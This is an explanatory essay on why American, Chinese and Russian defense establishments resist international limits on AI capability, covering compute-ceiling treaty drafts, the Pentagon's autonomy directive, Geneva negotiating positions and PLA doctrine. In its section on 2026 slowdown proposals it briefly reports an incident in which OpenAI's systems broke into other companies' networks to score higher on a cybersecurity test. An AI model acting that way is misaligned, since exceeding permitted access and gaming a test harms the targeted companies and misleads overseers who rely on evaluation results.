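# Why defense establishments refuse limits on national AI capability

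## What a limit on military AI would restrict, and who would refuse it

An international limit on military artificial intelligence is an agreement among states to restrict the AI they build or what their armed forces may use it for. Governments have discussed such limits since 2014, mainly in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. Those talks concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. Meanwhile, AI has become a general-purpose technology with many civilian and military uses. Some researchers and company heads now want states to restrict the most capable models, whatever their purpose.

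The United States, China and Russia have accepted no binding international limit on how capable their AI may become. Much of the resistance comes from their defense establishments (the defense ministries, armed forces, military research bodies and the political leaders who direct them). These establishments want to protect sovereign AI capability, meaning AI that a state can build, run and control without permission from another state or a company.

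### Four kinds of limit

A rule can first take hold during training, when a model acquires its abilities from data. A ceiling on training compute limits how much computing power a developer may use for this, usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with such a ceiling. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants to halt work towards AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task. The draft would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. This ceiling is low enough that some existing models would have broken it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B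 took about 5 × 10^24.

Some proposals would ban a class of system rather than limit the number of operations used to train it. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public supports it. Such a ban needs a definition, and somebody has to judge whether a half-finished system falls under it. Other proposals would restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how states could check compliance with research restrictions, but leaves open exactly which research they should cover. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run at the compute ceiling would in two years produce a system that takes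 nine times as much compute today, so their draft restricts both compute and research.

Rules on use apply to the finished system, so a government can follow them and still train the largest model it can afford. For example, several states have given assurances that AI will not take over decisions to launch nuclear weapons, which does not limit the models they train. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep to even that restriction.

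A requirement to disclose information or admit inspectors need not forbid anything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which foreign inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. A far milder measure is the channel for handling AI-related incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Inspection is especially difficult for a defense ministry because some of the chips may be in buildings it keeps secret.

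Development limits govern what a state may research, train or build. They include training ceilings, bans on a class of system and restrictions on research. A cap is a development limit that sets an agreed ceiling on how capable AI may become, most often measured by training compute. Use rules restrict how a state may use AI but not what it may develop. A government can therefore consistently accept a use rule and refuse every development limit, so evidence about one is weaker evidence about the other than it may seem.

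### Why a training ceiling would bind a defense program

A treaty limiting training compute would affect the US armed forces even if it never mentioned weapons, because they use models that companies train for general use. The Pentagon's general AI portal, GenAI.mil, offers Google's Gemini, and on August 31, 2026, officials announced the addition of xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). An official said that more than two million people used the portal in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The military also uses commercial models in its operations. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude in Operation Epic Fury through Maven, a military software platform from Palantir (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing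 Down an Old System*).

Military AI starts with a general model that a company trains, which is the expensive part. Engineers then adapt the model to military work and install it on a classified network. If a treaty stops the training run, they have no better model to adapt. Changing suppliers would not help, because the treaty would hold every company's models to the same level. The Pentagon can already switch companies. In September 2026 it was about to move all its classified work off Anthropic's models, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported early deployments of "military-tuned frontier AI models", frontier models being the most capable general models of their time.

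Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a defense ministry could hardly train its own model without outside monitoring. The draft would forbid anyone to keep, outside a monitored facility, more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a military laboratory with even a modest cluster would have to let monitors in or obtain an exemption. An exemption would probably defeat the treaty's purpose, because a general model trained for the army can also do a company's research, and a rival would assume it was being used that way.

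*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes limiting compute for military AI while leaving civilian development unrestricted. The proposal depends on what the paper presents as a hypothesis, that compute tracks particular risks more closely in military applications than in AI generally. Even if research confirms this, military compute seems hard to separate from civilian compute when the armed forces get their models from the same companies as everyone else. The examples here are American, and Chinese and Russian forces publish far less about the models they use.

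### Who speaks for defense

In the United States, the president commands the armed forces and directs the Department of Defense, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025 and is also called the Pentagon. Its secretary issues the directives that bind the services. The White House also sets policy toward the companies that supply the AI models. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that when the White House published the order and accord in September 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office recently became the Super Intelligence Office on Trump's orders. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found outside experts urging the renamed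 office to tell the public as much as its predecessor had.

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party, not the state. The Central Military Commission, chaired by Party leader Xi Jinping, commands them. The Ministry of National Defense commands no troops and mostly handles military diplomacy and the press. Ideas about future war come largely from the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research institute, whose staff publish books and journal articles. Their work can shape the commission's decisions but does not have the force of an order.

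Russia's president is commander-in-chief and chairs the Security Council, which includes the heads of the main ministries and intelligence services. The council prepares the security strategies that the president signs. The defense ministry runs the armed forces and buys their equipment.

Yet the person who publicly refuses a limit is usually a diplomat. Foreign ministries conduct the negotiations, and officials in the capital settle the position privately before a delegate speaks. Foreign ministries also respond to proposals made outside negotiations. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace of AI development. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied for China two days later. In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), Guo warned against fear-mongering and "vicious competition" and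 asked all parties to promote open and inclusive development. He did not mention the PLA. Outsiders cannot tell from such remarks whether the military demanded the answer, shaped it or merely raised no objection.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A binding directive is the strongest evidence of policy because officers have to follow it. It shows what the forces may and may not do, though often not why. A strategy is the next strongest. It shows what leaders want and how they rank their aims, but it may not be funded. Statements in a negotiation show the position a government will defend in front of others, though delegates sometimes overstate a position to have something to trade. A vote on a resolution is harder to misread because it is a yes, a no or an abstention on a fixed text. But a government risks little by its vote when the resolution is non-binding, and its reasons are not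 recorded unless the delegation explains them. Military journals rank lower because their contributors disagree with one another and their views bind no one. Outside analysis has no authority, but it is often the only source that connects the others.

These sources are ranked by authority, and the less authoritative ones may be more candid. For example, a PLA researcher writing for other officers can describe a fear that no Chinese diplomat would voice in Geneva.

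The same caution applies to motives, which may be stated or inferred. Governments give stated reasons in official documents, speeches or negotiating statements, while analysts infer reasons from a government's conduct, budgets or interests. In September 2026, Trump's stated reason for dismissing a slowdown was competition. "Whoever wins AI, wins!" he wrote in a social media post quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*. The article reported that Xi had also rejected the idea, but the remarks it quoted were Guo's, and they attacked the tone of the American debate without saying what China would do if offered a cap. Two analysts offered inferred reasons for China's position, and both may be right. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a rare chance to reshape the technological balance of power. Paul Triolo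 of the advisory firm DGA said that Xi wants a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models.

The reasons analysts infer for another country's behavior can also reflect the views of their own country. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not visibly talk or act as though it were racing to superintelligence, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgment that people associated with the United States constructed almost all of that story. If so, an American official who cites China's race as a reason to refuse limits is relying on a disputed inference, whether or not the official is sincere. Analysts can test that inference by looking at what China has built and bought.

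### From weapons rules to a training cap

Nobody has formally proposed a treaty capping AI training to these three governments. Their refusals have mostly concerned rules on weapons and on use, so any account of how they would respond to a cap is largely extrapolation. The extrapolation is reasonable, since a state that will not give up a single type of weapon seems unlikely to give up the technology behind many of them. It could still be wrong, because a training cap, unlike a ban on one weapon, would also hold back the rival's whole program, and large stocks of chips may be easier to find than software inside a drone.

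Pentagon officials have responded to calls to slow AI development at least twice. In May 2023, two months after an open letter asked laboratories to pause training their largest models for six months, the department's chief information officer, John Sherman, answered "No", according to *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023). In September 2026, the Pentagon's top AI officer said of calls for a slowdown that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to Graham. These remarks are better evidence of how the Pentagon would respond to a limit on AI capability than anything said about autonomous weapons. But the open letter proposed no treaty, and "unilateral" describes stopping alone, so neither official was responding to an offer in which China would accept the same limit and let inspectors check it.

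Scher and colleagues have drafted the fullest version of such an offer. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. Members would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. They would respond to violations with sanctions and, if those failed, act to disrupt the offending project. The restrictions could last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist and that the United States would give up its technological lead. The Pentagon would likely raise similar objections.

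The proposals that drew most attention in 2026 are more modest. In July, staff at AI companies signed a petition titled "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) connects the growing support for a slowdown with an incident in which OpenAI's systems broke into other companies' networks to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, then set out a plan in which outside evaluators work inside each company, companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, so the plan would limit the speed of development without capping it, and he presents it as compatible with keeping the American lead. This aroused suspicion in China, where a professor at the University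 of Hong Kong told Forlini that the letter was an attempt to hold on to a vanishing advantage.

In November Amodei outlined possible US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The essay rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, an argument a defense ministry could also make. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal, resuming only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

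Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington on September 24, between Amodei's two essays. They set up a channel for dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a further exchange due in November, and agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) lists no cap on training among the results.

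## The United States from 2012 to 2024: refusing limits first on weapons, then on models

American officials were resisting limits on AI weapons that choose their own targets a decade before anyone asked them to restrict the training of models. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published a report calling for a treaty to ban such weapons before any army had one. Two days later the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes as the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. The department must have been drafting the directive for months, so it was hardly a reply to the report. But the two documents set out a choice that has divided governments ever since, between giving up these weapons and keeping them under a state's own supervision.

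### Directive 3000.09: review without a ban

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) lets three groups of weapons go through the ordinary procurement process. Semi-autonomous weapons qualify because they engage only targets that a person has selected. Autonomous weapons qualify if a person supervises them, they defend a manned base, ship or vehicle against attacks that come very fast or in great numbers, and they do not select people as targets. Autonomous systems also qualify if they use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

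Three senior officials must approve any other autonomous weapon, such as a drone that searches for tanks and attacks them unaided, before formal development starts and again before the forces receive it. They are the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At the earlier stage, they check that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon will break off or ask for instructions if an attack runs longer than intended, that engineers have a plan for testing it against a realistic enemy, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive all of this except the legal review. The directive does not apply to cyberspace systems.

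The early check covers development, so the directive governs more than the use of weapons. But the Pentagon wrote it, applies it and can waive or rewrite it, and no other government has any say. American diplomats were careful not to overstate it. In *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, Meier (2015) told delegates in Geneva that the directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of lethal autonomous weapons.

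The word "appropriate" can be interpreted broadly. In August 2018 the US delegation explained its view in a working paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*. It argued that armed forces had already made sensible use of autonomy to identify and select targets and to determine when to engage them. A system might, for instance, operate only within certain geographic boundaries. On this reading, a commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on, without seeing the target it then picks.

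The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The new version clarified which weapons need the senior review, and a Department of Defense summary adds that systems using AI must be consistent with the department's ethical principles. An unnamed official quoted by the department called the update "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) objected that the policy makes it easier to keep developing autonomous weapons and repeats the vague wording of 2012. Both descriptions suggest that the policy had changed little. The 2023 version was still in place when the order to rewrite it came in 2026.

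### The Third Offset and the value of autonomy

Two years after the original directive, the Pentagon made autonomy central to a new offset strategy, a plan to deter a great power without matching the size of its forces. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, described two earlier offset strategies in the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* (2015). In the 1950s the United States relied on tactical nuclear weapons to deter a conventional attack on Western Europe. When the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity in the 1970s, the Pentagon turned to conventional weapons that almost never miss.

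Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the third offset strategy in November 2014. In *A Game-Changing Third Offset Strategy*, Hagel (2014) said that Russia and China had been investing heavily to reduce the American military advantage while US forces spent more than a decade on stability operations. "America does not believe in sending our troops into a fair fight," he said, and he listed robotics and autonomous systems first among the technologies he wanted. A year later, in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) was more specific, saying that at least two large states were spending to reach rough parity with the United States in guided munitions and that Iran and Hezbollah could now get the same technologies.

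Autonomy promised practical benefits. Breaking Defense's *Hagel Lists Key Technologies For US Military; Launches 'Offset Strategy'* (2014) explains that remotely controlled aircraft needed many people to watch over them while personnel costs were rising. They also needed an unbroken radio link, which a capable enemy could jam. A weapon that can keep operating without the link avoids both problems. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work also cited speed, since missiles and cyberattacks can arrive faster than a person can react. Israel's Iron Dome was already identifying which incoming rockets would land on empty ground and leaving those alone, without human help.

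Work's plan had five parts, connected by a learning network: learning machines, machines that help people decide, equipment that assists soldiers, manned and unmanned systems that fight together, and autonomous weapons. Work said that only people should decide when to use lethal force, though he wanted machines to protect forces under attack at machine speed. A ban on autonomous weapons would formally have removed only one of the five parts, but it would probably have put others under suspicion, because a drone that fights alongside a pilot may differ from one that fights alone only in its software.

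Work said the Pentagon was making a bet. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the department, believed that AI had reached an inflection point but could not prove it. Work expected the 2017 budget to include roughly $12 billion to $15 billion for war games, experiments and demonstrations to test whether the idea was sound.

Work also expected authoritarian governments to automate their forces completely, because they regard people as the weak link. He called this a hypothesis and based it on how the Soviet Union had planned its own precision weapons, and on a remark by Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, that a fully robotic unit might soon conduct operations independently. He warned that no American advantage would last. In 1975 the Pentagon had known that the Soviet Union could not follow it into information technology. But AI came from commercial companies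 and would be available to everybody, so the United States could only hope to stay what he called a "fast leader".

A country with a shrinking lead might gain from limits that preserved it, but only if its rival accepted second place and kept its word. Work's view of authoritarian governments gave little reason to expect either. The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body created by Congress, later opposed a ban on autonomous weapons partly because it doubted that rivals would comply.

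### What American diplomats argued in Geneva

American diplomats made a different case at the Geneva talks, which had begun in May 2014, six months before Hagel's speech. They spoke mostly about timing, law and civilians.

At first, US officials called talk of a ban, or of any other specific measure, "premature", according to the Arms Control Association. Twenty Nobel Peace Prize winners had endorsed a ban in an open letter to the first meeting. Stephen Townley, who led the US delegation, complained that people still imagined a humanoid machine choosing targets in a crowded city. A year later, Meier also called it premature to try to determine where the discussions should lead. In November 2017, the United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* proposed that governments identify characteristics of these weapons instead of negotiating a definition.

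This argument has some merit, because a treaty definition is hard to change and the delegates in 2014 were trying to describe weapons that mostly did not exist. But the Pentagon had defined an autonomous weapon in 2012, well enough to tell officers which projects needed approval. Under a treaty, it could no longer have revised the definition on its own.

Another working paper, the United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), which shares its title with the directive, makes the legal argument that existing law suffices. It says the law of war places duties on states and people, and does not require a weapon to judge whether its target is a military objective or whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. Homing missiles have never had to make those judgments. The commander makes them, and may not use the weapon if the expected harm to civilians is excessive. The paper concludes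 that autonomy is not illegal in itself, and that lawyers can review each new weapon as they review any other.

This describes the law persuasively but does not show that the law is adequate. Supporters of a ban worried that a commander may be unable to foresee what a self-targeting weapon will attack. The American paper accepts that accidents and malfunctions do not violate the law of war even when civilians die, and that the law gives no simple answer on how much care a commander owes, though a clearer rule would be desirable in such cases.

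### Does autonomy spare civilians?

The most ambitious American argument was humanitarian. In April 2018 the U.S. delegation submitted *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, which concludes that states should encourage these technologies, not stigmatize or ban them. It lists five ways autonomy could protect civilians, with examples mostly from equipment that armed forces already had.

| How autonomy might help | An example from the paper | What selects the target |
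|---|---|---|
| Munitions that destroy or disable themselves | Anti-aircraft rounds that self-destruct after a miss | The gun's crew |
| Better awareness of civilians | Software that finds objects in surveillance video | Nothing; it informs analysts |
| Better forecasts of a strike's effects | Planning tools that estimate collateral damage in minutes | A human planner |
| Automated targeting | A missile that locks on after launch | The operator, who launches it at an intended target |
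| Less need to return fire at once | Phalanx guns that shoot down rockets and mortar rounds | The gun system, against projectiles |

In most of these cases a person chooses the target, so a ban on weapons that choose their own targets would not affect them. The Pentagon's directive classifies missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous. The paper's most famous example has the same weakness. For seven years American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, and then a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Those bombs were far more precise than their predecessors, but an airman aimed the laser, so they were not autonomous in any sense relevant to the Geneva talks.

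The Phalanx guns are a better example, as is the CBU-105, a bomb whose submunitions use sensors to find and attack armored vehicles. They support a narrower conclusion, that a treaty should allow defensive systems and perhaps weapons that target only objects such as tanks. In 2012, the directive similarly exempted supervised defensive systems from senior review if they did not target people.

The paper gives little evidence of results. For several of the weapons, its footnotes cite the manufacturers' own product pages, and it never compares civilian deaths with and without a given system. Precision may also lead to more attacks. In the 2017 paper, the United States wrote that "smart" weapons would allow attacks in circumstances where "dumb" ones would cause significant or excessive civilian casualties. Some of those attacks would replace bloodier ones, but others would not otherwise have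 happened. In the same paragraph, the United States denied that states with smart weapons are necessarily obliged to use them. It thus cited the protection of civilians as a reason not to restrict the technology, while declining a duty to use it that would have made that protection more certain.

The paper closes by suggesting that autonomy could produce entirely new ways to spare civilians. Perhaps it could, but one can say the same against a limit on almost any technology. The delegation kept to its argument in September 2020, when the United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) proposed that the expert group catalog examples under the same five headings.

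The humanitarian case may have been a cover for the Third Offset, but no document proves it. The 2018 paper never mentions China or Russia, although the Pentagon was mentioning them constantly at home. The paper does say openly that precise weapons serve military efficiency as well as civilians.

### The 2018 strategy and the cost of going without AI

The Pentagon drew up an AI strategy in the same year. Early in the published summary, it warned that China, Russia and others were making significant investments in military AI, which threatened to erode American advantages. It said that "failure to adopt AI" would leave the armed forces with outdated systems irrelevant to the country's defense and erode cohesion among allies. The United States would also lose access to markets, which would lower its standard of living, and societies built on individual freedom would face growing challenges.

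Of the losses on this list, only the outdated systems are strictly military. The strategy covers maintenance, supply, recruiting, health care and cyber defense as well as combat, and it treats AI as something that will change every industry. In Geneva the Americans had been defending a class of weapon. Anyone who believed this list would have reason to oppose a limit on AI in general, even one that exempted weapons.

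The summary gives no evidence for these consequences and no estimate of their size. It also compares only two outcomes: the United States adopts AI, or it fails to while its rivals carry on. It leaves out a ceiling that holds everyone to the same level, under which American forces would still adopt whatever AI the ceiling allowed. The omission is understandable, since nobody was proposing such a ceiling in 2018. But when somebody did ask for a halt five years later, the officials who responded made the same comparison.

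### The refusal moves to models

The open letter of March 2023 came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The letter called for a brief pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. It said that outsiders should be able to verify the pause and that all key actors should join, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The pause would have limited AI development and was not aimed at weapons.

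Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, responded on May 3 at TechNet Cyber, a Baltimore conference run by AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023) reported that he did not favor a pause, "because if we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas", and that he added, "We've got to keep moving." Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023) reported that he also suggested a global halt would be nearly impossible to implement. Three weeks later, at the GEOINT Symposium, an intelligence conference in St. Louis, he took the same position on the intelligence agencies and, in Demarest's account, warned that a pause risked ceding AI hegemony to China or Russia.

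Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, said at the Baltimore conference that the United States would lose its leadership if it stopped for six months. His argument applied Work's contest of fast leaders and fast followers to the training of models. Opponents of a slowdown inside and outside the Trump administration were still making this argument in 2026, when more than 1,300 AI workers called for one. They asked "What about China?" and feared losing a lead that they put at roughly six months, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

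Neither Sherman nor Martell offered evidence that six months would be decisive. The Pentagon was not yet making much use of such models, so the two officials were protecting what the models might become. Martell told the same audience that clean data and a good dashboard would satisfy the vast majority of the AI requests he received. Demarest mentions at least 685 AI projects at the Pentagon, but that count dates from early 2021, two years before GPT-4, and a pause on models larger than GPT-4 would not have affected most of those projects.

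Martell nevertheless said he was "scared to death" of the technology because he feared people would trust fluent answers that nobody had validated. He asked the audience to find ways to detect when an adversary was using generative AI to sway Americans. He wanted safeguards and testing while development continued, a position much like the one his government was taking abroad.

Sherman's "if we stop" leaves out the other key actors who were also supposed to stop. If Nextgov understood him correctly, he left them out because he thought a worldwide halt could not work. In that case, the refusal depended on a judgment about whether governments could make rivals comply, about which he gave no details.

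### The rules Washington accepted

In February 2023, a few weeks before the pause letter, the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The launch took place in The Hague at the first of the REAIM summits, a series of international meetings on responsible military AI. By the end of 2024, more than fifty states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

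States that endorse the declaration undertake to review the legality of their military AI, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train the people who operate it, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09, so the Pentagon could support it without changing its policy. The declaration is not legally binding. Its provisions on development, such as a call for methods that others can audit, concern how carefully a state builds its AI and do not limit how capable the systems may be. The first version also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but American officials dropped that passage from the revised text of November 2023.

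The federal government came closer to regulating the models themselves in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The order did not limit the size of those runs, so a company that had filed its report could still train a larger model. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, covered AI in the defense and intelligence agencies. An accompanying framework prohibited some uses. Agencies could not, for example, use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or take humans out of the president's decisions to launch nuclear weapons. But the memorandum promoted AI development. It made American leadership in AI a national security aim and directed agencies to adopt frontier models faster, attract foreign experts,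 and help industry get the chips and electricity it needed. Government scientists would test new models for dangers such as assistance with cyberattacks, but companies took part voluntarily and the testers could not block a release. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that trustworthy rules would help the agencies move faster, so the limits on use were part of a plan for more capability. The Trump administration has since rescinded the memorandum, which it could do without consulting any other government.

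The United States made only one of these commitments together with China. In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment matters because a mistake could kill millions of people, but Washington gave up nothing by agreeing, since the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop. The two leaders announced no way to verify compliance. The commitment still allowed AI to analyze satellite images and attack warnings for the people making the decision, and both countries could keep it while training any model they chose.

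## China since 2016: the doctrine of intelligentized warfare

In April 2018, China announced in Geneva that it wanted a treaty against using fully autonomous weapons. It seemed readier to prohibit autonomous weapons than the United States, which presented its humanitarian case for them at the same meeting. But the treaty China had in mind would have let every state go on developing and building these weapons. That made it easier to reconcile with the doctrine the PLA was adopting at the time, which treats AI as decisive in war.

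### Three stages of war

Intelligentized warfare is the PLA's term for war in which AI shapes command, weapons and the pace of operations. PLA theorists treat it as the latest of three stages, after mechanized and informatized warfare. According to NIDS (2022), the research institute of Japan's defense ministry, the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a standard work by the Academy of Military Science, named materials, energy and information as the essential elements of war. A mechanized army wins with materials and energy, in the form of tanks, aircraft and explosives. An informatized army networks its units and sensors so that its commanders know more than the enemy. An intelligentized army adds AI that interprets this information and helps to act on it. In a definition that NIDS quotes, Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University expects such a war to extend beyond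 land, sea, air, space and computer networks to an "intellectual" domain.

AI is meant to relieve the data overload that informatization created. Once an army has connected thousands of sensors, its staff receive more data than they can read, and some of it is false. In December 2020 an article in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, called this an "information explosion" and argued that armies needed intelligent technology to cope with it. The article, which the newsletter Pekingnology translated in *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*, also describes how unmanned vehicles should develop. At first a person operates the vehicle directly, then only assists it, and later only authorizes what it does. The vehicle then becomes fully autonomous and finally adapts itself.

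In command, AI would forecast events, compare plans and recommend targets. Many armed forces want such tools, but the PLA may also want them to compensate for officers whose judgment it does not trust. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) suggest this in *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

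The PLA plans to use these abilities to paralyze an opposing force by striking the communication networks, sensors and command posts that hold it together, an approach called system destruction warfare. Under a related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, AI helps find the enemy's weak points. Both depend on hitting the right targets before the enemy can move or repair them.

### A decision cycle with and without AI

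John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. American and Chinese forces are both experimenting with AI to get through the cycle faster. Suppose a Chinese commander wants to hit a warship moving at 30 knots, and nobody can track it continuously after the first sighting. The times below are invented to illustrate why the PLA cares so much about speed.

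| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Observe: find the ship in satellite and radar data | 30 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Orient: compare other sensors and identify the ship | 15 minutes | 1 minute |
| Decide: weigh the options and give the order | 20 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Act: the missile flies to the area | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 75 minutes | 20 minutes |

In 75 minutes the ship can travel about 69 kilometers in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of roughly 15,000 square kilometers. In 20 minutes it can travel less than 19 kilometers, which reduces the area to about 1,100 square kilometers. The area grows with the square of the delay, so shortening the cycle from 75 minutes to 20 cuts the area the missile must search to about a fourteenth.

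The ship's crew has a cycle too. If they need half an hour to realize someone has found them and to launch decoys, the slow attack comes too late and the fast one succeeds. If AI then cuts the crew's time to ten minutes, the attacker loses the advantage and needs a better system. A commander who thinks this way wants to be faster than the opponent, so no particular level of AI is ever enough.

The example also weakens the case against a cap on the most capable models. Most of the time saved comes from recognizing a ship in an image and matching data from several sensors, which fairly small specialized models can do. The decision still takes seven minutes because a person makes it. A much more capable general model might prepare better options, but the largest remaining saving would come from letting the machine give the order, which is a choice about how AI is used rather than how capable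 it is.

### From AlphaGo to the current five-year plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The game is about territory and encirclement and has far too many positions for anyone to calculate. Chinese officers discussed the match at seminars, and some took it as evidence that a machine could one day help plan a military campaign.

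In July 2017, China's government published a national AI plan that aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030 and called for AI in military command, war games and equipment. The plan also promised deeper international cooperation on AI law, and Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, considered China's part in the Geneva talks consistent with that promise. In autumn 2017, Xi Jinping told the 19th Party Congress to speed up the development of an intelligent military. Debate in the PLA suddenly became active, though NIDS found it unclear how far the participants had worked out how intelligent war differed from informatized war.

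China's 2019 defense white paper made the forecast official, stating that war was evolving toward intelligentization. War on the Rocks points out that the 2002 white paper had made almost the same prediction about informatization. Chinese military writers then argued for years over what that meant before their answers became doctrine. The 2019 statement therefore mainly opened a debate. The 2019 paper also admitted that the PLA lagged far behind the world's leading militaries and warned that new technology could take it by surprise.

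In November 2020 the Party's proposal for the five-year plan of 2021 to 2025 called for the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Xu Qiliang, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, wrote in the People's Daily that mechanization was the foundation, informatization the leading element and intelligentization the direction. He added that the PLA could not finish one stage before starting the next because "we must keep up with the pace of the times". On the day the article appeared, the defense ministry announced that the PLA had basically achieved mechanization, a goal dating from the 1950s.

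The National Defense University had revised its version of *The Science of Military Strategy* that August. Its postscript gave the shift from informatized to intelligentized war as a reason for the revision, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook*. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, reads the book as a decisive turn in doctrine. The book shows what officers were learning, but "codifying" is a strong word for a textbook, which has no authority over what the military buys or builds.

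In his report to the 20th Party Congress in October 2022, Xi told the PLA to study informatized and intelligent warfare and to build unmanned, intelligent forces more quickly. In its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Party kept the three-part formula and added that China should develop ways to counter unmanned, intelligent forces.

Party congress reports, five-year plans and white papers are official policy, although white papers are also written for foreign readers. Xu's article was an authoritative explanation of policy. PLA Daily commentary shows which ideas the military wants to spread, while textbooks and journal articles are scholarship.

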